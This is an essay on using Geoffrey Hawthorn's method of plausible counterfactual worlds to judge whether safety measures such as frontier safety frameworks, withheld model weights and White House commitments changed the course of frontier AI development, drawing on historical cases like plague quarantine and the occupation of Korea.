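# Using Geoffrey Hawthorn's plausible worlds to judge whether a safety intervention changed frontier AI development

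## What it means for a safety measure to change the course of AI development

Frontier AI usually means the most capable AI systems of the day. Since 2023, the companies that build these systems and several governments have adopted measures meant to make them less dangerous, from testing rules to voluntary pledges. People disagree about whether the measures have changed anything. Nearly every side relies on a claim about how things would have gone without the measures, which nobody has observed.

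There is no agreed line where the frontier begins. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose models that take large amounts of data and computing power to train. Its examples from March 2025 came from eight developers: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI.

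A safety intervention is a policy, release decision, standard or technique that someone adopts, at least in part, to reduce risks from AI. The words "at least in part" are needed because motives mix: a company can hold a model back from criminals and from competitors at the same time. One example of each kind:

- Policy: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, ties the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models' capabilities are.
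- Release decision: in 2020 OpenAI published its research paper on the language model GPT-3 but kept the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, to itself.
- Standard: Content Credentials, from an industry coalition, gives companies a common way to record where an image or a recording came from.
- Technique: reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

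### Four questions about a trajectory

The course of frontier AI development is the timing, order, content and distribution of its capabilities and safeguards over a stated period. A safety measure can change any of these, so there are four separate questions to ask: when a capability arrived, in what order capabilities and the defences against them appeared, what safeguards came with them, and who had access.

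OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Models like it became much more accessible to outsiders only in May 2022, when Meta released OPT-175B, according to Ben Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, a study for the research group Rethink Priorities. A decision to withhold weights could therefore delay outsiders' access to such models by months or years without changing when the first one is published.

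A safety measure can change a model's safeguards without changing its release date. In May 2025, as Bommasani and colleagues note, Anthropic reported that it had added protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Those protections changed the content of the trajectory even if the model came out on the same day it would have without them. A measure can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), describes work on "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies while slowing down hazardous ones. Such a programme could succeed without delaying AI as a whole.

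The period matters too. A three-month delay is large over one year and may be gone after five.

### Adoption, compliance and effect

People often confuse three claims about an intervention, each of which needs its own evidence: that a company adopted it, that the company complied with it, and that events differed because of it.

Adoption is easy to establish because it usually leaves a public document. In September 2023, companies began to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that tie safeguards or limits on release to a model's dangerous capabilities. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness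 in China* (2025).

Compliance is harder to establish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because most of the frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist. Companies also revise their rules. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and version 3.4 in 2026, so "Anthropic complied" means little without a version and a date. Companies also have a motive to comply only on the surface, since a real pause in development costs a great deal of money.

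The most detailed attempt to measure compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies, starting in 2023. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. A zero on an indicator meant only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that kept a commitment without publishing such evidence would still lose the point.

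Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, but Wang and colleagues remark that market forces clearly reward this anyway. A company that wants customers would tell them what its product does even without a White House commitment. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for the commitment on labelling the origin of AI-generated images and sound, but only six of those build models that produce either. The other eight got full marks without having to do anything. To address this, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose what they did after signing, so that outsiders can tell whether they acted differently than they would have otherwise. Without such disclosures, a score of 83% is evidence that a company complied, but very weak evidence that the commitments changed what it did.

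### An invented case

Alder is an imaginary company that builds frontier models. In March its board votes that no model may go on sale until outside testers have spent sixty days checking whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Engineers finish the next model on June 1. The testers spend sixty days on it, find nothing that needs to change, and approve it at the end of July. Alder starts selling the model on August 15.

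Alder adopted the rule and complied with it, as the testers' invoices would prove. But Alder also needed a new data centre to serve the model, and the builders had agreed a year earlier to hand it over on August 15. Without the rule, Alder would have sold the same model with the same safeguards to the same customers on the same day. No rival changed its plans. The answers to all four questions are the same with or without the rule, so the rule did not affect the trajectory over that period.

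In another version of this example, the only difference is that the testers publish their findings, which show that the model is very good at finding a certain kind of software flaw. Alder's own staff had never looked for this skill, and customers would have taken most of a year to notice it. A rival company, Birch, reads the findings, moves a hundred engineers onto the problem and ships a comparable model nine months sooner than it had planned. By following a safety rule exactly, Alder has caused a dangerous capability to arrive sooner.

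Something a little like this happened with Gopher, DeepMind's large language model of 2021. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that the people who worked on Gopher had started scaling up language models soon after October 2019 because they wanted to use them in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Irving added that GPT-3 then gave the effort an extra push inside DeepMind, so we can't tell from his testimony how much of the speed came from the safety motive.

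A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some past fact had been different. An example from the Alder story is "If Alder's board had voted the rule down in March, the model would have gone on sale before August 15", which is false in the first version of the story. The antecedent is the supposed change to the past, here the board rejecting the rule. The consequent is the outcome that would supposedly follow, here the earlier sale. The branching point is the moment when the alternative past departs from the actual one, here the board meeting in March.

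The answer can depend on the choice of branching point. The first version could also include an offer from the builders, made in April, to finish by early July for an extra fee. Alder's managers turned it down because the testers would hold the model back until the end of July anyway. If the rule is removed in March, the managers have a good reason to pay, and the model goes on sale in July. If the rule is removed on June 1, when the model is finished and the builders' offer has long expired, the model still goes on sale on August 15. The rule therefore delayed the model by about a month or not at all, depending on when the two histories diverge, and anyone who claims an effect has to name that moment. The builders' offer and the email that turned it down are the evidence that would settle the matter.

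### Why no experiment can settle it

A medical researcher can test a treatment by giving it to a random half of the patients and comparing the two groups. AI researchers can test a technique in a similar way by training the same model twice, once with human feedback and once without, and comparing the answers. This experiment shows how the technique affects a model, but it can't show how the technique changed the industry, because nobody can rerun 2020 with the GPT-3 paper unpublished.

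There are too few frontier companies to estimate a measure's effect by comparing them instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts the small number of firms as an advantage, since the law can keep track of a handful of them without a much larger state. But eight or sixteen companies would be a small sample even if someone had assigned the measures at random, and the companies chose for themselves. The seven that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69% on the scorecard, against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business practices better. If they are right, the gap reflects which companies signed early, and signing itself may have had no effect.

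The developers also react to each other, which makes the comparison unreliable even where the numbers are sufficient. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to eighteen months. Cottier could not tell whether the speedup came from inside knowledge, the published paper or the excitement afterwards. But if the true figure is near the middle of that range, a rival that never adopted a measure can't serve as a control group, because the adopting company's actions may have sped it up or slowed it down.

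Randomised trials are therefore a poor standard for this subject. Bommasani and colleagues reach the same view about AI policy in general. They also count historical cases, modelling and simulation as evidence, because they consider the science too immature for policymakers to wait for trials.

Historians cannot rely on experiments. In *Plausible Worlds*, Hawthorn (1991) argued that an explanation of an event is only as strong as the alternatives it suggests. He thought that deciding which alternatives were possible takes practical judgement about human affairs, not a general theory of them.

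### What exists so far

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies Hawthorn's method to frontier AI. Researchers have published a fair amount of related work, some of it on the same question using other methods.

Cottier's study comes closest. To work out how early GPT-3 arrived, Cottier estimated in three ways when the field would have expected such a model. The average trend in training compute pointed to June 2022. The same trend, after an allowance for unusually large projects, pointed to July 2020. A remark by one researcher at an AI safety lab suggested May 2021. Weighted at 30%, 50% and 20%, these estimates put GPT-3 about 11 months ahead of expectations, with a range of 5 to 17 months. The work is careful, and Cottier openly acknowledges that an off-hand comment carries a fifth of the weight. But the study measures how surprising GPT-3 was. Cottier has only some testimony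 and a best guess about what managers at Google would have decided without it.

*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* is a full alternative history in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, never influenced the people who went on to found the big laboratories, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed. In this history, AI progress starts more slowly but ends faster, with much less attention to safety. The story responds to the common complaint that the safety movement started the AI race, and it is a useful reminder that the alternative to a safety-minded laboratory might be a careless one. As its author admits, it doesn't prove anything about what would have happened. It removes several people and three companies at once, and it also requires ASML, the Dutch firm with a monopoly on a key chipmaking technology, to license that technology to other companies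 during the pandemic.

A narrower dispute is over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback hastened dangerous AI. Paul Christiano, one of the technique's developers, has defended the work, arguing among other things that it mattered little to companies' profits and that other methods worked nearly as well. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI company Conjecture attacks the general form of this defence, that advancing capabilities does little harm if others would soon have done the same. Both sides are making counterfactual claims, which are hard to support without evidence about what particular people at other laboratories were about to do.

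Other writers apply historical counterfactuals to AI policy but take their cases from outside AI. Bommasani and colleagues study the early internet, tobacco and the energy industry, and identify moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. Historians of technology have debated the method. The essay *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, on the site Technology's Stories, distinguishes a causal use of counterfactuals from a critical one, which people use to remind readers that a technology could have served other interests. Judging whether a safety intervention changed AI development requires the causal use.

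Two recent papers are less relevant to this question than they sound. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) contains a mathematical model of a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, but the model is for designing future limits on the pace of AI, not for judging past ones. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) treats AI as a tool for exploring counterfactual history, not as its subject.

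Maas surveys technologies that people delayed or gave up, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and draws lessons for AI. Most usefully, Maas warns that proposals nobody built are easier to forget than weapons that exist, and that later observers tend to assume an abandoned technology could never have worked. An AI company's decision not to train or release a model would be as easy to miss, and the company itself would hold most of the records.

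## Hawthorn's account of possible and plausible pasts

Geoffrey Hawthorn taught at Cambridge and wrote *Plausible Worlds* about explanation in history and the social sciences. The book combines a philosophical argument with four long case studies: the decline of plague in Europe, birth rates in France and England, the American occupation of Korea after 1945, and an altarpiece in Siena. In *Had Lenin's train collided with the Berlin-Basle express*, the historian Charles Maier (1992) summarized the argument and all four cases for the London Review of Books. He admired the book but disagreed with much of it.

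### Why an explanation implies alternatives

A historian who writes that quarantine ended the plague in western Europe also implies something about pasts that never happened. Without quarantine the plague should have lasted longer, and with an earlier quarantine it might have ended sooner. If a reader has good reason to disbelieve both, the explanation is doubtful. Hawthorn (1991) writes in *Duccio's painting*, the book's fourth chapter, that "possibilities increase under explanation". Each cause that a historian names could have been absent or weaker, so an explanation with more causes implies more possible pasts.

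Some historians reject the study of possible pasts. Maier calls them factualists, because they think historians can study only what they believe actually happened. Maier, like Hawthorn, answers that historians constantly test stories about what might have happened. Anyone who explains why the First World War broke out has to show why the crisis of 1914 did not end some other way, or why some other cause did not bring the war about.

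We still need to know which alternatives deserve attention. Hawthorn (1991) opens his first chapter, *Counterfactuals, explanation and understanding*, with what the historian E. H. Carr called a parlour game. Ferdinand and Isabella conquered Granada, the last Muslim state in Spain, in 1492. In the game, which Hawthorn takes from the writer Philip Guedalla, the Moorish king Boabdil beats them at Lanjarón in 1491. Historians in that world find any other result inconceivable. Scholars in Granada write the *Cambridge History of Islam*, and in 1808 the king of Granada gives the British invaluable help against Napoleon.

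The invented historians are a good joke about hindsight, but Napoleon's presence is harder to justify. Although a Muslim kingdom with its own alliances has lasted three extra centuries in Spain, the same man still comes to power in France and interferes in Spain in the same year as in real history. A historian who wants to explain something needs a reason for keeping Napoleon, even if a player of the game can keep whatever is fun.

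### Changing one thing at a time

Hawthorn takes one objection to counterfactuals more seriously than the factualists' complaint. It goes back to the philosopher Leibniz, who held that everything in a world has fixed relations with everything else in it, past, present and future. If so, nobody can change one fact and leave the rest alone. In Maier's example, a historian who wonders only why the United States dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima would, on Leibniz's view, have to recalculate every turn of events since the Creation.

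Ideally, a historian would use John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which compares two situations that are alike in every respect except one and attributes any difference in the results to that one respect. Chemists can arrange such a comparison in a laboratory, but Mill doubted that the method would work for societies, where no one can alter a single factor in isolation.

But anyone who fully accepts Leibniz's objection has to give up saying that quarantine ended the plague, as well as saying what would have happened without quarantine, because both claims single out one of many entangled circumstances as the cause. Few historians would accept that. They need to know only whether the changes that spread from the antecedent would reach the outcome they are studying within the period they are studying, which doesn't require a world identical to ours in everything but the antecedent.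 A Muslim Granada would probably change who rules France over three centuries, but it might change very little outside Andalusia over three weeks.

In *Counterfactuals* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known general account of what makes a counterfactual true. Roughly, he held that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if, among the worlds where A happens, C happens in the ones most like ours. He also held that these other worlds are real and that there are infinitely many of them. Hawthorn rejects this. Maier adds that if counterfactuals did require a multitude of real worlds, most people of common sense would sooner give up counterfactuals. Even if the worlds existed, they would be little help to a historian, since nobody can visit one to see whether it resembles ours. The historian would still have the difficult task of judging which alternative is "most like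 ours" using only evidence from this world.

Hawthorn finds more to use in the social theorist Jon Elster, who made two demands in *Logic and Society* (1978). The first is that the alternative should develop consistently out of a single branching point and be "capable of insertion into the real past." Hawthorn accepts this demand, which excludes any alternative whose preconditions did not yet exist. Historians can check for those preconditions in documents from the branching point, which will show which ones were in place.

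Elster's second demand is that a counterfactual should come with a general theory of how events of that kind happen. To say that lighter taxes would have lowered the French birth rate, for example, one would need a general account of how families respond to taxes. Hawthorn rejects this demand because, in Maier's account, it treats human conduct as if it obeyed laws like those of physics. He wants a judgement about particular people, in their circumstances, with the choices they faced. He extends this even to what historians call structures, the large, slow-changing features of a society. He describes a structure as a state of affairs that "just happens not to have been much changed."

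Hawthorn limits this refusal in the chapter on Duccio, where he grants that explanations may draw on theory, and that when they do, the plausibility of the alternatives counts for or against the theory. A theory can suggest that something was possible, but whether it was possible in Siena in 1310 or Washington in 1945 has to be judged separately.

### Rules for choosing an alternative

The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, warns that people construct "counterfactuals of convenience" to support an interpretation or a political preference they already have. Preventing this requires limits on which pasts to consider, and Hawthorn sets them throughout his argument. Maier picks out several of these limits, and the historian of economics Mary Morgan (2025), in *Alternative worlds*, condenses the method into three rules. Morgan's chapter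 appeared in *Modeling the Possible*, a collection by Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues.

Morgan's first rule is that the historian should start from the world as it was, choosing a starting point that is based on facts and does not require rewriting everything before it. The second is to identify what in that world would have driven events along the new path. The last is to use theories and models as little as possible, unless they fit the circumstances very closely.

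Morgan applies the recipe to a famous work of economic history from 1964, well before Hawthorn's book. Robert Fogel asked how much the American economy would have grown in the nineteenth century without railways. He kept the rest of the economy as it was, because supposing that nobody had invented the steam engine would have changed far too much. For the period up to 1890, he worked out what it would have cost to move the four main crops by water and road. To do this, he mapped canals that nobody had dug and estimated which parts of the West farmers would have left unsettled. Events in this alternative America follow from people responding to costs just as real Americans did. Fogel concluded that the railways had been worth about one year's growth.

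Other economists thought the figure absurdly small. They mainly complained that Fogel had left out manufacturing, passengers, shops and finance, and few objected to the counterfactual itself. Morgan therefore judges the path plausible but the final answer implausible, because it is incomplete. An alternative can satisfy all three rules at its branching point and still lead to an implausible number.

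Morgan's example of breaking the rules is a light-hearted 1983 paper by the economist McAfee, who used a mathematical model to ask what the year 2000 would have been like if Columbus had fallen off the edge of a flat earth.

Another of Hawthorn's rules is that historians may not give people in the past an understanding they did not have. In his example, they cannot suppose that Europeans worked out the cause of plague earlier than they did. Scientists identified the bacterium only in 1894. A city council in 1600 could still have shut its gates and isolated the sick, since other councils did so without knowing about bacteria.

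The historian may also vary people's choices but not their characters. Maier's examples of changed characters are a Richelieu who cared less about the power of the French state and a Hitler less obsessed with Jews. These would have been different people, so a story about them doesn't explain what the real ones did. Maier understands Hawthorn to exclude accidents, such as the sudden death of a leader, on similar grounds, because historians have to work with the people history actually produced.

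Maier objects to this, with good reason. Historians often ask what would have happened if Lincoln or Franz Ferdinand had escaped assassination, or if Roosevelt had lived longer, to learn how much depended on one person and how much on circumstances. Maier also sees an inconsistency in Hawthorn, who defends contingency when a whole society might have gone another way but dismisses it when a bullet might have missed.

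Hawthorn could reply that his explanations are about options, and that removing Lincoln helps to measure how much Lincoln mattered but doesn't tell us which options Lincoln had. That reply justifies setting accidents aside when the subject is a decision, but it doesn't make them implausible. A bullet that misses fits easily into the real past, so it passes the test that Hawthorn took from Elster.

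The last rule is about the distance between the branching point and the outcome. Most historians will argue over whether the Bolsheviks would have taken power in 1917 if Lenin's train had crashed, or if Kerensky, the head of the provisional government, had opened armistice talks. Maier sees no sense in asking whether they would have done so if Peter the Great had lost the battle of Poltava in 1709, because too much happened in between for anyone to trace the consequences. But a branching point can also be too close to the outcome. If the alternative begins the night before the revolution, hardly anything except luck can differ, and the historian learns nothing about the deeper causes. Maier points out that nobody can fix the right distance in advance.

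These rules also apply to Alder, the invented AI company whose board voted in March for sixty days of outside testing. We may suppose that the board voted the other way, particularly if the minutes record an argument, but not that Alder's staff already knew about the dangerous skill that only the testers found, or that a board of cautious people was secretly reckless. If we start the alternative history on August 14, the day before the model went on sale, removing the testing rule could change almost nothing.

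### Plague and the power to impose quarantine

Plague returned to Europe repeatedly after the Black Death of the fourteenth century before fading. Maier lists three explanations that Hawthorn considers: the bacteria became less deadly, the rodents that carried them changed, or people learned to enforce quarantine.

Each explanation suggests its own alternative past. If the bacteria had weakened, the plague would have faded whatever governments did. Hawthorn finds no proof of this, or that doctors had learned anything important. Maier doesn't report a separate verdict on the rodents. The best defence was to keep carriers out and separate the victims from everyone else. Only a few cities had the determination and the power to do that, so Hawthorn concludes that the capacity of institutions did most to halt the disease. In the plausible world that goes with this conclusion, plague did less harm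 in some parts of Europe because their governments could enforce a quarantine.

Unlike with many counterfactuals, a historian can look for evidence of what would have happened here, because some cities did have strict quarantines. But the comparison is imperfect. Rosalind Mitchison, a historian at Edinburgh, wrote to the London Review of Books in March 1992 to complain that the review treated quarantine as a local matter. She cited more recent work, according to which the Austrian Empire ran a system of quarantine and espionage along its contacts with the Turkish Empire, and all of western Europe benefited.

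That finding supports Hawthorn's general conclusion, since the Austrian system was clearly an institution. It also weakens any comparison between cities. A town with no quarantine might have escaped the plague because officials hundreds of miles away had stopped the carriers, and a historian who looked only at that town would conclude that quarantine made no difference.

### French and English births

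The second puzzle is why French married couples went on having more children than English ones until near the end of the eighteenth century. Hawthorn's answer, as Maier reports it, is that families at risk of destitution have many children as a form of insurance, as families in Bangladesh do. In England, social and political institutions protected people from the worst hardship. France had no such protection, and heavy taxes for the wars of Richelieu and later ministers kept peasants close to subsistence.

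In the alternative past, the French countryside has fewer births. French couples would only have had to feel safer, not learn anything new, provided that they could already limit their families when they wanted to. Hawthorn's argument seems to depend on their having that ability.

Maier thinks this case fails Hawthorn's own standard of plausibility. No measure of the tax burden exists across the two centuries, so nobody can show that the risk rose and fell as the explanation requires. It isn't clear that taxes count as a risk, since a peasant can expect them every year. And people who expect hard times usually have fewer children. Maier also doubts that French peasants gave up contraception because Richelieu had gone to war.

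Mitchison's letter further weakens both halves of the contrast between a protected England and an exposed France. It cites Peter Mathias and Patrick O'Brien, who had shown in 1976 that the English carried heavier taxes than the French in the eighteenth century. It also points to research on poor relief in France, which undermines the claim that the French had no safety net. Mitchison's third point, drawn from Tony Wrigley and Roger Schofield's work on how much the age and likelihood of marriage affected the birth rate, bears less directly on a puzzle about births within marriage.

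Hawthorn replied in April that the chapter discusses most of this evidence, and that Mitchison would have known this from reading it. Mitchison had written the letter in response to a review, and had said it was unclear whether the reviewer or the authors were out of touch. Hawthorn didn't say in the reply how the chapter deals with the tax figures.

One possible defence is that a nation's total taxes are the wrong measure. A richer country can pay more and still leave its poorest families further from hunger, especially if it also feeds them when the harvest fails. The argument needs evidence about which families paid and how close they were to destitution afterwards. The explanation from risk might survive with such evidence, but without it the figures from Mathias and O'Brien count against the part about taxes.

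If war taxes kept French births high, an alternative with fewer births needs a France that fought or taxed less. But Richelieu wanted above all to make the French state powerful, and Hawthorn's rules don't allow the historian to change that aim. The historian has to find a different decision Richelieu could have made with the same aim, such as another way of paying for the same war.

### The United States in Korea

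Japan ruled Korea from 1910 until its defeat in 1945. Soviet troops then occupied the north and American troops the south, with the border at the 38th parallel. The occupation lasted until 1948, when two competing authoritarian regimes took over, as the Asian Review of Books recounts in *A Fractured Liberation*. Two years later the regimes were at war, and the United States joined the fighting. The puzzle is how the United States, with so little earlier interest in Korea, became so deeply involved there, and whether it could have acted otherwise.

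Hawthorn names two alternatives. In one, the United States never moves to occupy the south. In the other, it occupies the south and then works to create a government for the whole country. The two diverge from actual history at different times, and Hawthorn judges them very differently.

Hawthorn thinks the first was a real option. In Maier's summary, no Korean issue before 1945 had required the Americans to have a policy. That is slightly too strong, because in 1943 Roosevelt, Churchill and Chiang Kai-shek promised that Korea would become independent "in due course." But the promise did not commit anyone to send soldiers. Soviet forces entered Korea in August 1945 and the Americans landed in September, so the alternative requires only that Washington decide against a landing and leave the peninsula to the Soviet Union, with no change in what anyone knew or in anyone's character.

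Truman could also have left Korea under Japanese administration, an option outside Hawthorn's pair. This was possible in the thin sense that no law of nature prevented it, and Japan had acquired Korea long before the war. But it wasn't plausible, because either Japanese troops would have had to stay or American troops would have had to enforce Japanese rule over people to whom the Allies had promised independence. A president who chose that in 1945 would have been so unlike Truman that the story would explain nothing about Truman's decisions.

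The second alternative begins with American troops already in the south. By then, Hawthorn argues, the United States "could not easily and without loss" have done anything very different from what it did. On his account other options remained, but each would now have involved some loss, and Maier adds that withdrawal became less plausible as time went on. Leaving would have meant abandoning the south to whoever could seize it. Forming a single government required Soviet agreement, and American and Soviet negotiators met in 1946 and 1947 without reaching one. A historian who calls this alternative plausible would have to show that the people in Washington were prepared to accept the loss.

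So the United States could have stayed out of Korea in the summer of 1945 but could hardly have done so a year or two later, although most of the same people were in charge. The builders' offer to Alder lapsed in much the same way. When someone says that a government or a company "had no choice", that may be true of the week of the decision but not of the month before it.

Hawthorn's reason for the narrowing is less satisfying. "Powers expand to pre-empt; and great powers expand greatly," Hawthorn writes, which sounds like the kind of general law about human conduct that the rest of the book does without. Taken literally, it would also have ruled out the first option along with the second, because the United States was already a great power in the summer of 1945. Hawthorn can't hold both that great powers must expand and that this one could have stayed at home. The more charitable reading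 is that the remark describes a temptation to expand, which was easier to resist before the troops had landed.

Haggard and Kang (2025) argue in *The Division of Korea* that the division helped to cause the Cold War, and that historians are wrong to treat it as a result. If they are right, the first option, staying out, was at least as open as Hawthorn thought, because no established superpower conflict forced the Americans to draw a line across the peninsula. But the consequences of staying out become much harder to trace. Leibniz's worry applies again, because a historian who removes the division can no longer keep the rest of the Cold War as it was.

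Hawthorn uses the alternatives to show what the statesmen had to weigh, and does not judge whether they chose well. Maier also notices a pattern across the cases, which Hawthorn seems to have intended. Hawthorn traces disease, birth rates and artistic styles to politics, although they look slow and impersonal. In the Korean case, foreign policy was hard to change, even though it looks like a matter of free decisions.

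### Duccio's altarpiece

In the early fourteenth century Duccio painted an altarpiece for the cathedral of Siena. Cimabue and Giotto, who worked in nearby Florence, were moving towards perspective and a more natural way of showing figures in space. Hawthorn asks why Duccio did not follow them.

According to Maier, Hawthorn concludes that Duccio knew about the new manner and had the skill for it, but had less reason to want it. Duccio's idea of the sacred and his patrons' requirements for the altarpiece made perspective less attractive than it was in Florence. Christian artists had spent a thousand years developing ways to show events that were both human and divine, and a realistic room seen at an angle might have made such events look ordinary. Maier notes that Hawthorn follows other authorities here.

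Duccio therefore had the ability to paint an altarpiece with perspective. To make it plausible that he would have done so, the historian has to change what he and his patrons wanted, and the rule about character allows very little change of that kind.

Hawthorn has another reason for including a painting. The chapter's opening distinguishes a theory of how something came about from a theory of how we should see it. New possibilities for the plague, French births or Korea may change how we explain those events, but not how we describe them. With the altarpiece, they change the description too. If we ask why Duccio "failed" to achieve perspective, we assume that painting was heading there and that Siena had fallen behind. Once we see that Duccio could have painted differently and had grounds not to, we have a choice to explain instead of a failure. People who say that an AI company "delayed"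 a model often make a similar assumption, that release was the normal course of events, which is part of what they need to establish.

### "Understanding more and knowing less"

Hawthorn concludes that success in history and the social sciences consists in "understanding more and knowing less." The division of Korea is an example. Someone who has read little about Korea may be quite certain that the Cold War divided it. After working through the alternatives, the same person understands the decision better and can say which options were open in the summer of 1945, which of them closed, and what drawbacks each would have had. But they are less sure of the result, because the division no longer looks inevitable and nobody can check what would have happened if Washington had stayed out.

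Hawthorn's reply to Mitchison contains a practical version of the same idea. Mitchison had written that many historians dislike counterfactuals because it is hard to know enough about a period to insert one properly. Hawthorn asked how historians can tell when they know enough. He answered that they should test their explanations against the alternatives those explanations suggest, and that for some of these there will be evidence from elsewhere. His case studies have such evidence to varying degrees. Cities with quarantines, English families and Florentine painters all existed, and each resembles the alternative in question. Korea has no such obvious comparison, so that case depends more on judgement about a few people in Washington.

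The publisher quotes two favourable opinions of the book, though publishers rarely quote unfavourable ones. The philosopher Richard Rorty found Hawthorn's answers persuasive, and Allan Megill, in the American Historical Review, wanted the book on the reading lists of advanced courses.

Maier is less satisfied with Hawthorn's ending, which distinguishes the actual from the possible, and wonders why it doesn't distinguish the plausible from the implausible. This matters because anyone who wants to know whether a measure made a difference has to rank the alternatives by plausibility. Hawthorn mostly gives examples of good ranking rather than a procedure for it, which is one reason later writers drew up lists of criteria.

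Maier's main complaint is that Hawthorn is too uncomfortable with theory to admit that we need one to construct any plausible world. Maier agrees that no theory can tell us which counterfactual to accept. But a historian who says what would have happened must have some idea of how one thing leads to another, and that idea is already a small theory.

Hawthorn could answer that this objection confuses using a general idea with relying on it for proof. The comparison with Bangladesh suggests that poor families may treat children as insurance, but only evidence about French peasants could establish that they did so. Hawthorn's remark that explanations may draw on theory fits this answer well.

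The answer works better for some cases than for others. In Korea, a few people made the decision within a few weeks and left records of what they were considering, so a historian can judge their options with very little theory. Millions of French couples left almost no record of why they had another child, so Hawthorn's account of them depends mostly on the general idea about risk. When Maier and Mitchison attacked that idea, he had no testimony from the couples to support it. Decisions at AI companies are closer to the Korean case, provided that the companies let someone read the records.

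## Tests for whether an alternative past is plausible

Many of the writers who later turned plausibility into a checklist were political scientists. They also drew on the sociologist Max Weber, who argued in 1905 that an alternative past should change as little of the real one as possible. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin published a set of criteria in 1996. In the same volume, James Fearon called for causes and effects that are close together. Richard Ned Lebow proposed eight criteria in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (2000), half of them adapted from Tetlock and Belkin. Levy's 2015 list also has eight.

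The lists overlap a good deal. They include tests of whether the claim is clear, whether the antecedent could have happened, whether the steps after it are coherent, and whether anyone could trace the consequent.

### Stating the claim

Lebow expects anyone who proposes an alternative past to state the antecedent, the consequent, the principle that connects them, and the conditions the antecedent would need. Some historians have argued, for example, that timely public health measures could have saved many Europeans from the Black Death. Those measures would have required people to know that human action could affect the spread of disease, and rulers to be able to restrict trade over the objections of rich merchants. Lebow considers both conditions unrealistic for the fourteenth century. The phrase "if there had been a quarantine" could describe this claim or one about a single city in 1600,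 which would need much less.

The consequent has to be specified with the same care. In *The Possibilities of History*, the philosopher Daniel Nolan supposes that Abraham Lincoln survived in 1865. The United States would plausibly still have existed in 1990, but Nolan thinks there is no right answer about who would have been its president, because many continuations of the story are equally good, and they all include a United States but have different presidents. Lebow similarly asks researchers to say whether they are predicting one specific world, any world with a certain feature, or only a world different from ours.

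A claim about AI can fail for the same reason. Probably no one could establish that, without the GPT-3 paper, Google would have finished its first comparable model in March 2022, but evidence could support the claim that Google would have finished it later than it did.

### Changing as little as possible

The practical reason for Weber's rule, which later writers call the minimal rewrite, is that the more a historian changes people's values, goals and surroundings, the harder it is to predict what those people would do.

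Lebow illustrates this with Ronald Reagan's part in ending the Cold War. To find out how much Reagan mattered, a historian could suppose that the bullet John Hinckley fired at him in 1981 lodged a few millimetres closer to a vital organ. Supposing instead that Reagan lost the 1980 election would require a complicated series of changes to American politics, some of which might have affected the Cold War whoever was president.

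Hawthorn excluded accidents, but Lebow thinks accidents, illnesses and undelivered messages make the best antecedents because so little else has to change. Franz Ferdinand's car stopped in front of his assassin in Sarajevo because the procession had taken a wrong turn. If the drivers had kept to the planned route, he could easily have survived.

A small change to the past can still be a bad one. Pascal suggested that the history of Rome might have been different if Cleopatra had had an uglier nose. Lebow considers this change arbitrary because nothing in the situation would have given her a different nose, whereas the drivers in Sarajevo could easily have avoided their wrong turn. He also prefers several small, realistic changes to a single unrealistic one. The historian Niall Ferguson, who has edited a book of counterfactuals, is stricter and accepts only alternatives that people at the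 time considered and recorded.

The historian Frank Gavin, in a commentary on Levy's list, worried that the minimal rewrite favours causes that are easy to imagine away. Elman, Ferguson and Mueller (2017) report his concern in *Forum on "Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis"*, a set of essays about the list and the responses to it. A historian can easily imagine the past without a wrong turn but can hardly imagine it without the rivalry between Austria and Serbia, and so may come to think that the wrong turn mattered more. Similarly, someone who studies AI can easily imagine that a board voted differently, but will find it much harder to imagine that computer chips did not get cheaper, even though chip prices may have had more effect on the pace of development.

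### Miracle worlds

Lebow calls an alternative past a plausible world if it fits readers' understanding of what was technologically, culturally and otherwise possible at the time. He calls one that breaks those limits a miracle world, a name he adapts from Fearon. Tetlock and Belkin give the example of a world in which the Bosnians were dolphins and NATO therefore came to their rescue sooner. The example is a way of asking whether NATO was slow to act because so many of the victims were Muslims, not a way of explaining the war in Bosnia.

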